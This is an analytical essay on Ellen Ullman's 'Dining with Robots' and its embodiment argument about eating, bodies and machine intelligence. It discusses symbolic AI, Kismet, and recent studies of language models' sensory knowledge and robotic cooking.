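# Ellen Ullman's "Dining with Robots": eating, the body and machine intelligence

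## The essay and the argument it continues

Ellen Ullman, an American writer who spent twenty years as a programmer, published "Dining with Robots" in the quarterly magazine *The American Scholar* on September 1, 2004. The essay is short and often comic, beginning with a recipe for beef and ending in a supermarket. Ullman argues that human intelligence depends on having a body that gets hungry, eats and enjoys eating, and that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics have missed this. Her argument is a version of embodiment, the idea that thinking depends on having a particular kind of body and living in the world with it. She had set out much of the reasoning two years earlier in "Programming the Post-Human", a longer and more combative piece.

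Ullman, a New Yorker born in 1949, studied English at Cornell and taught herself to program. She wrote her first program in 1978, according to the author's note in her collection *Life in Code* (2017). *Elegance and Entropy*, a 1997 Salon interview, describes her as an engineer who writes code and also writes about what that is like. Her memoir *Close to the Machine* came out the same year, followed by the novels *The Bug* (2003) and *By Blood* (2012). At one job interview, an engineer told her that she would be translating between the extraordinarily intelligent and the ordinarily intelligent. Rahel Aima retells the story in a Bookforum review of *Life in Code* and adds that Ullman came to accept "translator" as the best description of what she had done. Ullman was an onlooker in the AI debates of the late 1970s and early 1980s, a working programmer who found the questions alluring. For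 the two essays, she relied on reading and on interviews with the researchers.

By 2004 Ullman was a contributing editor at *The American Scholar* and wrote its "Scientific Method" column each autumn, according to the WELL's *Ellen Ullman The Bug*, an online discussion with her. She dedicated "Dining with Robots" to the memory of Julia Child, the cookbook writer and television cook, who had died that August. Three "Best American" anthologies of 2005 include the essay. The Nashville Public Library catalogue lists it in the contents of *The Best American Essays*, where it is one of two pieces that pay homage to Child, as the blogger lahosken noted in *Book Report* (2006). Folger and Weiner (2005) chose it for *The Best American Science & Nature Writing 2005*, and in the introduction Weiner dwells on Ullman's closing fear that people are making themselves more like computers. Alan Lightman,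 who edited *The Best American Science Writing 2005*, was more drawn to the pleasures a robot cannot have. A blog post by fullygoldy (2006), *Food Porn in Science*, includes his comment and long extracts from the essay.

Those extracts also show some of Ullman's changes for *Life in Code*. She changed the cow that a farmer had raised and butchered to a steer, moved the last dinner guest's departure from nearly two to 2:30, and added a few lines about the connections in the brain that a recipe-writing machine would have to reproduce.

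The essay has three scenes. In the first, Ullman reads Child's recipe for beef in a cream and mushroom sauce, more than twenty years after a programming instructor told her class that a program is like a recipe. She tries to imagine the program for it and finds that it never stops growing. In the second, some weeks later, she is setting a table for twelve when she imagines a robot among the guests and wonders what it could make of the forks, the wine and the pleasure people take in them. In the third, two days after the party, she is pushing a cart through a Safeway when she decides that the thing to fear is people who live like machines. Aima called the essay "especially lovely", though she found the rest of the collection often pedantic.

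### Computers, ants and accidents

"Programming the Post-Human" appeared in *Harper's Magazine* in October 2002. While she was still writing it, Ullman said in *Newish interview with Ellen Ullman* (2002) that the definition of "alive" and "sentient" was "much too important to leave to engineers". Sentience strictly means the capacity to feel, but Ullman often uses the word more loosely to mean human-like awareness and intelligence together, and she switches between the two meanings. The "post-human" of her title is a nonbiological sentient being whose abilities would exceed those of humans.

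Ullman's essay responds to a panel held at Stanford on April 1, 2000. Douglas Hofstadter, the computer scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had asked a group of roboticists and technologists whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, and he had deliberately left naysayers off the stage. He told the audience it was more amazing that life could come from inert matter than that it could change its material from carbon to something like silicon. Ullman, sitting in the balcony, muttered that the speakers were missing something, but she then had to ask herself what it was, since she could not quite believe in God or the soul. In the essay she tries to name what was missing without relying on either belief. She argues that computer science has described human beings as computers, as ants and as accidents.

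For the computer, Ullman goes back to Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a pioneer of AI, and closely reads a few pages of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Simon begins with a distinction most readers would accept between natural things, which are as the laws of nature make them, and artificial things, which are as a designer thinks they ought to be to serve some goal. He then describes an artifact, such as a clock built to keep time on a rolling ship, as an interface between its own substance and organization and the surroundings in which it has to work. He adds that this description also fits anything adapted to its situation, including living things that evolved. Ullman objects that by the sixth page, human beings have left the natural world and become artifacts. That makes it easy for Simon to recommend studying a different artifact in their place. He proposes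 a natural history of computers, which scientists could watch as they would watch rabbits or chipmunks, because computers seem to share properties with the human nervous system. Ullman calls this circular because researchers assume that the mind is like a computer, study the computer, and take the results for knowledge of the mind.

Part of this criticism is unfair to Simon. In the sentence Ullman quotes, he writes that a way of *viewing* artifacts also applies to things "that are not man-made". He still distinguishes grown things from made ones, and claims that one kind of analysis works for both. A doctor can likewise ask what load a heart can bear without claiming that it was manufactured. The charge of circularity holds up better. Simon reasoned from the premise that computers "are organized somewhat in the image of man", and as Ullman points out, he introduced it with an "if" but never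 went back to examine whether it was true. The early computer ENIAC was built to calculate the paths of artillery shells and was good at things people do badly. Barely twenty-five years later, people in the field were treating such machines as a model of human beings.

Ullman traces the comparison through Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher who called people "meat machines", to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected to copy a person's "mind file" onto silicon. She thinks early AI's products disappointed because it imitated only conscious, rule-based thought. Her argument from genetics is less convincing. In 2001 geneticists reported about 30,000 human genes, not the 100,000 given in textbooks, and Ullman concludes that DNA is not "code". The finding does count against the picture in which each gene makes one protein and the proteins add up to a person, but it hardly counts against code, since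 a short program can produce very complicated behaviour.

The ants come from Simon as well. He describes an ant crossing a beach. Drawn on paper, its path looks as intricate as a skier's, or as a student's search for a geometry proof, yet the ant is simple, and the intricacy comes from the pebbles and dunes in its way. Simon then proposes to explore the same hypothesis with "human being" in place of "ant". Roboticists took up the ant, as did researchers in artificial life (ALife), who write software meant to show the properties of living things. They drew from it the idea of emergence, that intelligence nobody designed will arise when enough simple parts act on one another. Ullman notices that they mostly forgot the beach, which made the ant's path complex in Simon's example.

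Her rebuttal draws on her work as a programmer. By the 1990s programmers were building software out of small "objects" that pass messages to one another, perhaps hundreds of them just to print a document. She writes that such systems do begin to run as if on their own, but then they crash and a person has to fix them. This argument has aged because it concerns code that people write by hand, whereas today's language models get their abilities from being trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A historical remark she makes in passing has held up better and may be the sharpest point in the essay. She notes that researchers pictured the mind as a single centralized reasoner when programs were single centralized blocks, and as a collection of small parts once programs were built that way. Either theory could still be true, but the fact that they followed programming fashion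 is reason for some suspicion.

Two of the people she interviewed had doubts of their own. Christopher Langton, a central figure in ALife, worried about how small the simple parts would have to be: cells, molecules or atoms. He asked her, "Where's the bottom of physics?" Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab and had spent years on insect-like robots, was by then trying to give a robot some grasp of its own states and the different states of others.

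The idea of "accidents" comes from Langton, who held that the creatures on earth are just the ones history happened to leave, out of the many evolution could have produced, so a science of life in general should not be limited to them. Thomas Ray, another ALife researcher, had his own list of two properties of life, self-replication and open-ended evolution, and software can have both.

Ullman finds a "disdain for the body" in all this. Simon set aside the whole person, "glands and viscera" included, to discuss only the thinking person. Kurzweil complained that much of a neuron's complexity goes into keeping it alive rather than helping it process information. Ray recommended separating one property of life from the rest to make it easier to study. Ullman likens such researchers to medieval theologians, and Mars Hill Audio's *imagining our selves in the image of our devices*, which takes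 up her essay, compares the whole field to ancient Gnosticism. Some of the passages she quotes do sound contemptuous, but Ray's sounds more like ordinary method, much as a chemist might purify a compound from a plant without disdaining the plant. The method works here only if sentience can be separated from the rest of a living creature.

### "Maybe yes"

Ullman's answer to that grew out of a conversation with Cynthia Breazeal, a former student of Brooks's at the MIT Media Lab. Breazeal had built Kismet, a robot with floppy ears and simulated emotions that was meant to learn from people as a child does. Ullman thought her a very thoughtful researcher with a sincere regard for emotional life. Ullman kept pressing her for a definition of "alive," and Breazeal, growing impatient, replied, "Do you have to go to the bathroom and eat to be alive?"

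Ullman heard distaste in the question. It seemed to her that Breazeal had named the most basic acts of bodily life to make them look ridiculous, even humiliating. Breazeal disagreed. ALife researchers, as she put it, have in mind a "set of animate qualities" that have nothing to do with reproduction or the bathroom.

Ullman kept thinking about the question and eventually answered, "Maybe yes." She considered how much of their time living creatures spend being hungry, eating, being full and excreting. She also noticed that words for these experiences have other meanings. "Hunger" can mean the need for food or passionate desire, a "satisfied" person may be well fed, sexually fulfilled or calm, and "shit" can refer to waste or express impatience. The more she thought about it, the surer she became that a creature that neither ate nor excreted would be shut out of huge parts of existence, and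 that no programmer could add them.

"Dining with Robots" grows from this answer, so the answer's scope matters. Breazeal had asked about being alive, and most biologists would say yes to her question taken literally, because most lists of what living things do include taking in nourishment and getting rid of waste. Grass does both in its own way, but few people conclude that it feels anything. Eating is therefore not enough for sentience, and Ullman needs to show that eating, or something that comes with it, is necessary. Her remarks about hunger and language support a more modest claim, that a being without appetites would fail to understand much of human life. Such a being might still feel pain or reason well about other things.

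She also argues for the stronger claim. She writes that intelligence is one of many strategies that evolved to help a creature stay alive, eat and produce others who will stay alive. Sentience, in her loose sense, comes from the body's desire to live, and from this particular body's desire. She writes that "Sentience is the crest of the body, not its crown"; a crest is part of the animal and can't be moved elsewhere. She lists what humans carry from their ancestors, including the brains of reptiles, the tails of tadpoles, and DNA in common with fungi and mice, and asks who could say which piece is useless. Aima quotes the passage in Bookforum and admires it as a comparison of human bodies to archival databases, although the essay argues against describing people as computers.

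Ullman bases her claim that bodies shape thought on the work of the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who wrote *Metaphors We Live By* and *Philosophy in the Flesh* together. They hold that most thinking is unconscious and works by metaphor, and that the body supplies most of the metaphors. In Lakoff's account, for instance, people's experience of pushing things with their muscles structures their concepts of cause and effect. He and Rafael Núñez extended the idea to mathematics. Lakoff and Johnson argue that the structure of reason itself comes from the details of the human body, a stronger claim than the obvious one that a reasoner needs some kind of body. Ullman's first inference from them is measured and leaves room for a different sort of mind. She says that a mind made of integrated circuits might have something called logic, but that it would not necessarily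 resemble human logic, and people might not recognize it as intelligence.

### Mammals and recognition

Ullman then narrows her argument to the mammal's body. Mammals have a limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion, and she writes that it lets them read the inner states of others of their kind. She concludes that sentience begins in social life, where creatures show each other fear, need and contentment. The biology is shaky, because her case against fish and reptiles is largely that people do not look for such exchanges in them, and she passes over birds, many of which live in pairs and flocks and feed their young for weeks. If reading one another is what matters, other animals that do it should count too.

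Breazeal's emphasis on social life does put her closer to the truth than the people who built logic engines, as Ullman grants. Ullman's complaint is about what lies behind Kismet's signals. Breazeal had said that Kismet, like a human infant, draws reactions from adults in order to learn. Ullman replies that an infant's need comes before its cry and that the infant's life depends on the response. She asks whether a creature whose flesh cannot hurt can feel fear. She is using sentience in the strict sense here, and the question is better than most of those she asks about intelligence.

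Ullman found what was missing when she talked with Brooks in his office in March 2001. She asked him whether people are just a set of tricks, and he said he thought so, himself included. She asked whether he knew what consciousness was. He said he didn't, and asked whether she knew what it was good for. She answered that humans are born helpless and survive only by making contact with other humans, so they must learn to tell friend from enemy and one individual from another. Recognizing others, she said, gives them the sense of being someone themselves. "Huh," Brooks said. "None of our robots can recognize their own kind."

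Ullman took several months to decide that machines lack mutual recognition, the moment when two creatures pick each other out from all others and each knows that the other has done so. She excludes simple identification. Robots could broadcast their serial numbers, and ants do something similar with pheromones, but creatures that recognize each other in her sense also help to create each other's identities. She moves quickly here from Brooks's point, which was about recognizing a kind, to a conclusion about individuals. She also offers no test for telling recognition from a good imitation of it, so Brooks can use the same sort of scene to support his own side. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) observes that people do not generally engage with inanimate objects the way they engage with a dog, but that people brought in off the street do engage with Kismet.

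In "Is Sadie the Cat a Trick?", written in 2003, Ullman describes getting out of her chair to pet a cheap robotic cat because it was whimpering. Afterwards she looked at her real cat, Sadie, purring in her lap, and wondered uneasily whether that was a program too. She never refutes the suspicion, but after Sadie died she could not let go of the feeling that there had been something between them one could call love.

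### Where else would it come from?

The 2002 essay is weakest where Ullman asks, rhetorically, where sentience would come from if not from the body's desire to live. Even if she is right that feeling and intelligence arose in animals because they helped animals survive, that history leaves open whether they could arise some other way. Birds evolved flight through bone, muscle and feathers, under pressure to feed and escape, but aeroplanes fly without any such history. Hofstadter was making much the same point at Stanford.

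Ullman replies that anyone who thinks sentience could arise in machines or software must believe that mind is separable from matter, and soul from body, but this does not follow. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom she quotes, holds that a very complex organization of matter separates the living from the dead. On his view, a mind always needs organized matter, though not necessarily flesh, and this view may be wrong but doesn't require a belief in souls.

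Elsewhere Ullman compares a simulated self to a weather simulation, which uses only some of the facts and predicts well for a few days before it breaks down. Her argument depends on simulation being difficult, and difficult problems sometimes become easier.

Ullman's better reply comes in the passages on the infant and the inherited body. The aeroplane comparison works because everyone knows what flying is and can see the aeroplane do it, but nobody has a comparable description of feeling. In the animals that people are surest can feel, feeling comes together with hunger, injury and the prospect of death. She asks which piece of this inheritance is useless, so anyone who proposes to remove a piece has to justify removing it. An animal's fear is about something that could happen to the animal. If nothing bad can happen to a robot, it is fair to ask what its fear would be about, and a researcher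 who thinks fear doesn't require a body at risk should explain what it does require. This argument doesn't prove that machines cannot feel, and it doesn't apply to a machine that did have something to lose.

Ullman may have sensed that her argument did not prove machine intelligence impossible. She included a "maybe" in her answer to Breazeal, and near the end of the essay she writes that the researchers who study social life are on the right path, though they must still find a way to program a self. Most of "Dining with Robots" depends only on the modest claim that a machine that never eats will miss much of what people know, and a cookbook is a reasonable place to test that claim.

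## The recipe as a computer program

In 1979 or 1980, Ullman took her only programming course, which began with the instructor comparing a program to a cake recipe. The ingredients were the machine resources a program needs to run. The method was a list of steps in plain language: preheat the oven, sift the dry ingredients, beat the eggs. The recipe branched where the cook had a choice, as a program does. The beating time was three minutes with a countertop mixer and four with a hand-held electric one. A reference to page 117 for varieties of yeast was a subroutine, a separate block of instructions that a program runs before returning to its place. The instructor drew it all as a flow chart that ended in "Let cool, slice, serve."

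Comparing a program to a recipe seems to be a standard lesson. The programmer lahosken also learned to code with this comparison and wondered whether it was universal. When Ullman was taught it, she had cooked nothing harder than poached eggs, and she did not think seriously about the comparison for another twenty-four years.

Computer scientists already knew that the comparison had a limit. Donald Knuth made the same comparison in the first volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, and *Code Stories* quotes the passage from the 1968 edition, which came out about a decade before Ullman's class. In the third-edition text, which InformIT's *The Art of Computer Programming* reproduces, Knuth gives an algorithm five features: it must end after a finite number of steps (finiteness), each step must be exact and unambiguous (definiteness), it has inputs, it has outputs, and its operations must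 be basic enough for a person to do with pencil and paper (effectiveness). A recipe has inputs and outputs and presumably comes to an end, Knuth writes, but it "notoriously lacks definiteness". A dash of salt is defined as less than an eighth of a teaspoon, but it is unclear whether to add it on top or at the side. An instruction to warm cognac in a small saucepan is enough for a trained chef but not for a computer.

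Knuth's objection is milder than Ullman's. He leaves open the possibility that someone could turn a recipe into an algorithm by filling in the details, and he joked about one day writing a book called "Algorithms for the Kitchen". His own example, a method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, has a similar gap. Mathematicians don't agree on the remainder of −8 divided by −π, so Knuth makes the method definite by accepting only positive whole numbers. AI researchers later took much the same approach to everyday life.

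### Important guests and a good red Bordeaux

The recipe that changed Ullman's mind was Child's *sauté de boeuf à la parisienne*, small pieces of filet in a cream and mushroom sauce. Ullman had bought the filet at a stall in San Francisco's Ferry Building, after a glass of Pinot Grigio had lowered her resistance to the prices, and she did not know what to do with red meat. Child and her co-authors recommend the dish for entertaining "important guests in a hurry". They promise a "nice brown outside" and a "rosy center", and they compare the sauce to the one in beef Stroganoff, which is more likely to curdle. They suggest serving the dish with rice, risotto or buttered potato balls, and "a good red Bordeaux wine".

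Ullman tried to imagine the program. She asked what would count as an important guest and how a programmer would explain having to give that person dinner. Stroganoff, the name of a noble family, led her into seven centuries of Russian history. Risotto led to the few regions that grow its rice and then to the way agriculture changed the earth, and the potato led to the Incas. Even curdling required the chemistry of milk proteins. The Bordeaux was worse than any of these. Every subroutine led to another, and she eventually gave up on the program and turned to the beef.

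All these phrases come from the paragraph that introduces the recipe. Programmers put remarks of that kind in comments, which are notes in a program that the machine skips. Knuth's algorithms have comments too, and he explains that they are for the reader and specify no actions. A program for the beef could mention the Stroganoffs in a comment, and removing it would not change the dish. The line about important guests looks like an if-statement, but it helps a person decide whether to make the dish at all, so it is meant for whoever runs the program.

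This reply works less well against the version in *Life in Code*, where Ullman added lines about a machine that writes recipes. Such a machine does need to know what people serve to guests they hope to impress, while the program in the printing that fullygoldy copied out is only for this recipe. The reply also fails for "nice brown" and "rosy" in either version, because those words tell the cook when to stop.

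### Brown outside, rosy centre

A programmer can put numbers to both phrases. Meat browns quickly once its surface is above about 140°C, and cooks usually call beef medium-rare, with a rosy middle, when the centre is at about 55 to 60°C. In pseudocode, the half-English in which programmers sketch a program, the instruction might look like this:

```
dry(beef)
heat(pan, high)
browned = 0 seconds
while browned < 120 seconds:
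    sear(beef) for 10 seconds, turning as needed
    if surface_temperature > 140°C: add 10 seconds to browned
    if centre_temperature > 60°C: stop and report "overdone"
while centre_temperature < 55°C: cook gently
serve(beef)
```

The code covers more of the cook's knowledge than one might expect. Child's two phrases together mean that the outside has to brown before too much heat reaches the middle, and the program tracks both. The first line matters for the same reason, since water on the meat holds the surface near 100°C until it boils off, which delays browning. A machine with one thermometer in the centre and another at the surface could run the whole program.

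The 120 seconds is a guess, and it stands in for most of what the code leaves out. Nothing about 140°C marks the point where brown becomes nice or, later, burnt. A camera could measure the colour directly, but someone would still have to choose the right colour, probably after looking at and tasting a lot of beef. The upper limit of 60°C is also a choice, and it can depend on who is coming to dinner. The US Department of Agriculture advises 63°C (145°F) and a three-minute rest for whole cuts, so a cook with a pregnant guest might raise the limit and accept meat that is less pink.

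Ullman anticipates the objection that a thermometer could replace these phrases. She writes that however well you translated them into temperatures, you would need "a mouth and eyes" to know what they mean. She runs together two claims about the recipe here. One is that there are too many associations for anyone to write down. The other is that some of them depend on having senses, so writing more would not help. A machine that held every recorded fact about beef and Bordeaux would answer the first claim but not the second.

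### Frames, micro-worlds and chairs

Ullman uses the first claim to explain what went wrong with symbolic AI, which relied on facts and rules written into a program by hand and was the dominant approach until the 1980s. As lahosken remarked, she was writing for non-technical people and did not go into the techniques that failed. In the book she names several of them in a single sentence, including "micro-worlds" and "frames".

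A micro-world was a domain small enough for programmers to describe completely. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, carried out commands in simple English about a world made of blocks. Micro-worlds applied Knuth's remedy of narrowing the inputs, and researchers hoped to make them gradually more realistic and join them together. Frames, which Marvin Minsky proposed in 1973, were meant for everyday situations such as a child's birthday party. The top level of a frame holds what is always true of the situation. Below it are slots for the particulars, filled by default with what is normally expected, so a program could assume there was a cake unless given other information.

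Roger Schank and his students at Yale wrote "scripts" along similar lines, the best known of which describes eating in a restaurant. The customer goes in, finds a table, orders, eats, tips the waitress and pays. In the script, he does all this to go "down in hunger and up in pleasure". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992), an early and persistent critic of AI, asks in *What Computers Still Can't Do* whether the waitress was wearing clothes, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. He argued that a program that couldn't answer such questions had understood nothing about restaurants, and that its correct answers were tricks or luck.

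To show how far hopes fell, Ullman quotes Minsky twice. In 1967 he expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation, and in 1982 he called it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The first quotation comes from his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, gives the full sentence, including a part Ullman cut, in which Minsky predicts that "few compartments of intellect" will stay beyond machines. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, traces the second quotation to an article by Gina Kolata in *Science* of 24 September 1982. The essay misdates the textbook to 1977, which is probably why it says that Minsky's mood changed completely in five years, when the change took fifteen.

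The two quotations are fair to Minsky but summarize the field poorly. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Only 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought such machines were more than fifty years away.

Ullman turns to Dreyfus to explain the failure. Minsky had used chairs to illustrate frames, and Dreyfus replied with a long list of the kinds of chair that anyone in his culture can sit in, from kitchen chairs to dentist's chairs, and of the ways to sit in them at dinners, interviews and concerts. Ullman adds her own dinner to the list, including the buttered potatoes. Unfortunately, an ellipsis in her quotation removes the words in which Dreyfus says that sitting in all these chairs takes a "repertoire of bodily skills", so he seems to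 be talking mainly about how many chairs there are. But the body was central to his point. He writes that chairs would be no good for sitting if human knees bent backwards like a flamingo's.

Dreyfus makes the same kind of argument about food. Patrick Winston had written a program at MIT that learned from examples to recognise an arch made of blocks. Winston granted that a flat rock can serve a hungry person as a table, and proposed that programmers could handle such cases by linking TABLE to FOOD with chains of pointers. Dreyfus answered that they would first have to write down much of what people know about eating simply from having a body, or else wait for computers with "human bodies and appetites". This argument, which he first published in 1979, is close to Ullman's second claim.

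### What a cook ignores

The first claim does not fit how people cook. They do not review the history of the potato before buttering one, and Ullman made the dish without finishing the program. A cook needs only a few of the associations at a time, and which ones depends on the circumstances. The price of Bordeaux matters if the cook is short of money, and the chemistry of milk matters if the sauce starts to separate. Programmers found it hard to get a machine to pick out the relevant associations without first checking all the others.

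Dreyfus contrasts areas where a programmer can settle beforehand what is relevant, such as chess, with ordinary conversation, where anything might be relevant. Even in chess, the difference between people and machines was large. A program that beat experts at a Minnesota tournament in 1977 examined around three million possible positions, while a master usually considered fewer than a hundred moves and played far better. A program that uses scripts to understand restaurants must first select the right script, and Schank had no account of how it would do so. People may go into a restaurant to make a phone call, look for a job or hide from the police.

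So Ullman's ever-growing recipe is a poor description of what a cook has in mind, though it describes fairly well what happened to the researchers who tried to write everything down. With language models, nobody has to enter the fact that Stroganoff was a family or that potatoes go with beef. A model learns such connections from its training text, and the wording of a request activates some of them and not others. Current models easily answer Dreyfus's questions about the waitress's clothes and the customer's ear. The first claim may explain something about symbolic AI, but it does not set a limit on machines in general.

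Dreyfus and Dreyfus would not have expected this. They thought neural networks, the family of learning programs that includes language models, deserved another chance, but they suspected that these would also run into the problem of common sense. They wrote that a network would have to share human needs and emotions and have a humanlike body that could be injured in order to form humanlike associations from its own experience. A language model learns from the writing of people who already have bodies and appetites rather than from its own experience, and it picks up many of their judgements about what is relevant along with the words.

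Recipes are a good test of how far this goes because they leave out so much. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (2025) uses recipes that professional chefs and editors wrote for the cooking programmes of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. The researchers labelled the state of the ingredients at each step, which recipes almost never mention, and had models infer it. Extra training on the task made models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) worse at it, so the researchers concluded that a model probably needs at least that many to learn the skill. A 72-billion-parameter model that handled both images and text did better than a text-only model of the same size. This is a single comparison, and the models may have differed in other ways, but it gives some support to the "eyes" in Ullman's phrase.

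*SIMMER* (2026), which tests six language models as kitchen planners, gives a rough measure of how much a recipe expands when every action is spelled out. Each model receives a description of a cooking task and has to produce the complete sequence of actions for a simulated kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 objects. The hundred tasks range from custard yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes. They take between 2 and 18 steps in ordinary language and an average of 26.6 actions in the simulator. Ullman's recipe expands infinitely, and these stay finite only because the kitchen is a micro-world that leaves out complications such as important guests. The researchers built this micro-world only to check the plans, whereas in 1970 it would have had to contain everything the planner knew.

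### At the stove

Machines do much worse at carrying out a plan. *Vela* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its developers used it to control a two-armed robot on wheels cooking an egg cake. They divided the job into four stages, the first of which was to fill a ladle with batter, pour it into the pan and put the ladle back. In ten trials of each stage, the robot succeeded 27 times out of 40, or 67.5 per cent. If success at one stage doesn't affect the next, the chance of completing all four in a row is at most about one in five.

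Errors built up in the same way in *LoLA* (2025), which tested robots on 22 small pizza-making tasks, such as spreading the sauce, and then on sequences of tasks lasting a little over two minutes on average. On the harder sequences, its method succeeded up to 2.67 times as often as an existing one, but success rates for all the methods were low. The *ALOHA2 Robot Kitchen Application Scenario Reproduction Report* (2025) describes a smaller trial, in which a robot made ten attempts at stir-frying after training on fifty fifteen-second demonstrations. The robot rarely stirred, though it got the spatula into the pan in nine attempts and out again in six.

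Fifty short demonstrations are very few, and more might well fix the stirring. Still, these failures come from gripping, pouring and timing, not from anything to do with Russian history or the Incas. Ullman's quotation from Dreyfus leaves out this sort of bodily skill, and written recipes contain very little of it. The failures support her view that cooking takes a body. They give less support to the idea that the body must also eat, since a robot could learn to stir, pour and brown the beef without tasting it.

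## The robot guest, taste and pleasure

As Ullman lays out the forks for her dinner party, she imagines that one of the guests is a social robot like Kismet. A good hostess would teach it about the meal. She expects that it could learn every piece of cutlery in an instant and would see at once why caviar needs a bone spoon, since metal reacts with the roe. But the robot doesn't eat, and it has a mouth only to put people at ease. She wonders how it could understand the way each fork or spoon brings food to a mouth, or the delight that follows. The wineglasses would be even harder to understand, because they are shaped to gather a smell and carry it to a nose.

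Then Ullman gets out the china and comes to a coffeepot made for serving coffee, not brewing it. At the end of a dinner, her mother used to sit beside the stacked cups, fill each one and pass it down the table. Ullman's guests walk over to a drip machine. Women's lives changed radically between the two customs, and she would not reverse that change, but she misses the world of those dinners. She decides there is no use explaining this to a robot, because the pot has led her to feelings she "can't explain even" to herself.

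The coffeepot is weak evidence for Ullman's case, because understanding it doesn't require a mouth. A twenty-five-year-old human guest would need the same explanation, and she gives it in a paragraph to readers who never met her mother. The forks and the wine are a better test, because the robot lacks a relevant sense.

### What Kismet needed

Breazeal expected robots to have needs of their own rather than human appetites, and Kismet was an early attempt to build some. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes Kismet as a robot head with three drives, which are internal variables that the machine acts to keep within a set range. The social drive pushed it to seek people, the stimulation drive to seek toys, and the fatigue drive to rest. Without the right stimulus, a drive grew more intense, as hunger does. A person playing at a comfortable distance brought the social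 drive back into its middle range, while one who came too close or moved too fast pushed it out of that range in the opposite direction.

The simulated emotions worked on a shorter timescale. The software tagged each significant event with three numbers between −1250 and +1250, for how arousing it was, how favourable it was, and whether to approach or withdraw. A threatening toy got 1200, −1000 and −1000. The tags fed competing processes with names such as fear, joy and sorrow, and the winner set the robot's face, posture and voice. A neglected Kismet went from bored to sorrowful, and its sad face was meant to bring someone back. When five women praised, scolded and soothed the robot in a study, several reported a strong emotional reaction to its saddened face, saying that they felt "terrible" or "guilty".

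Ullman complained in 2002 that an infant's cry has a real need behind it and Kismet's signals do not. This is only partly right, because something did lie behind Kismet's expressions: the drive changed first and the face followed. But a drive at its extreme did the robot no damage, and all three drives returned to normal when Kismet "slept", whereas sleep does not relieve an infant's hunger. Breazeal herself put "emotion" in quotation marks to show that she meant an analogy with animals, and she wanted people to treat Kismet as a socially responsive creature "before it is genuinely so".

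Her hopes for later robots went much further. Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* reports that she planned to make Kismet desire learning, and that she ultimately aimed to build a robot "that can be your friend". She told Ullman that robots would want what machines need, such as staying in good running order and keeping the attention of the people they rely on, and that they would be happy in their own way, as dolphins are. She said people would eventually have to consider the rights of such machines, because personhood is "a status granted to one another" and is not innately tied to carbon.

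This is largely right as a description of law and custom. Courts treat companies as persons, and slave-owning societies denied that status to enslaved people. But the denial wronged them, which makes sense only if they already had a claim to the status. So before granting it to a robot, people would want to know something about the robot itself, such as whether it can feel anything.

### Knowing about taste without tasting

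Ullman asks whether a creature that doesn't drink or taste can understand the pleasure of wine. She suggests that it may be impossible to know what taste is without having tasted, and she also doubts that a machine without an animal's needs could enjoy anything. These doubts call for different evidence. Language models provide some evidence on the first, because they are trained on a great deal of writing about food but have never eaten.

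*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Some questions, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct link to the senses. Others asked how much people experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers checked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agree with each other. It did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory questions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

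Ullman might have predicted that decline, but not its exceptions. Only GPT-4 matched human agreement on any of the senses or movement, and it did so on taste, touch, sight and the sense of the body's interior, according to the team's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023). In those ratings, which date from mid-2023, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement on taste by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05. GPT-4's training included images, which may have helped with sight and touch, but it had never tasted anything. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between people's ratings of taste and smell and those of GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

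Xu and colleagues first asked the model how much it experienced each word through the senses. It kept answering that it had no biological body, so they asked how much human beings experience it instead. The ratings therefore show only the model's knowledge of what people report, which a robot guest could get from cookbooks and wine columns.

Models have more trouble with smell. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, put 1,010 questions to 21 configurations of models, and the best scored 64.4 per cent. In one task, the model received a list of the molecules that something gives off and chose its source from four options. The thirty items included coffee, prawns and red wine, and three configurations got 80 per cent right. In another task, the model judged how alike two mixtures smell, again from four options, and none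 got more than 35 per cent right. The models went by how many molecules the mixtures shared, but mixtures with no molecules in common can smell alike. The study didn't test people for comparison, and few people could pick out red wine from a list of molecules. But comparing two smells is easy for someone who can sniff them both, so the result on mixtures is the closest to Ullman's point. The limit may not be permanent, since a specialised program trained on molecular structures has already described odours about as well as people do.

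Models also seem to have more information about the senses and feelings than they produce unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on fourteen scales, including one for taste and smell. The best model's correlation with human ratings was within about 0.1 of the level people reach. The models also listed free associations for 293 abstract nouns. On this task, no model's correlation with the human pattern exceeded 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and larger models did not do reliably better. Because the nouns were abstract, this result is little direct evidence of how a model would talk about Bordeaux. But it suggests that a robot guest could answer any question about the dinner and still make odd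 conversation.

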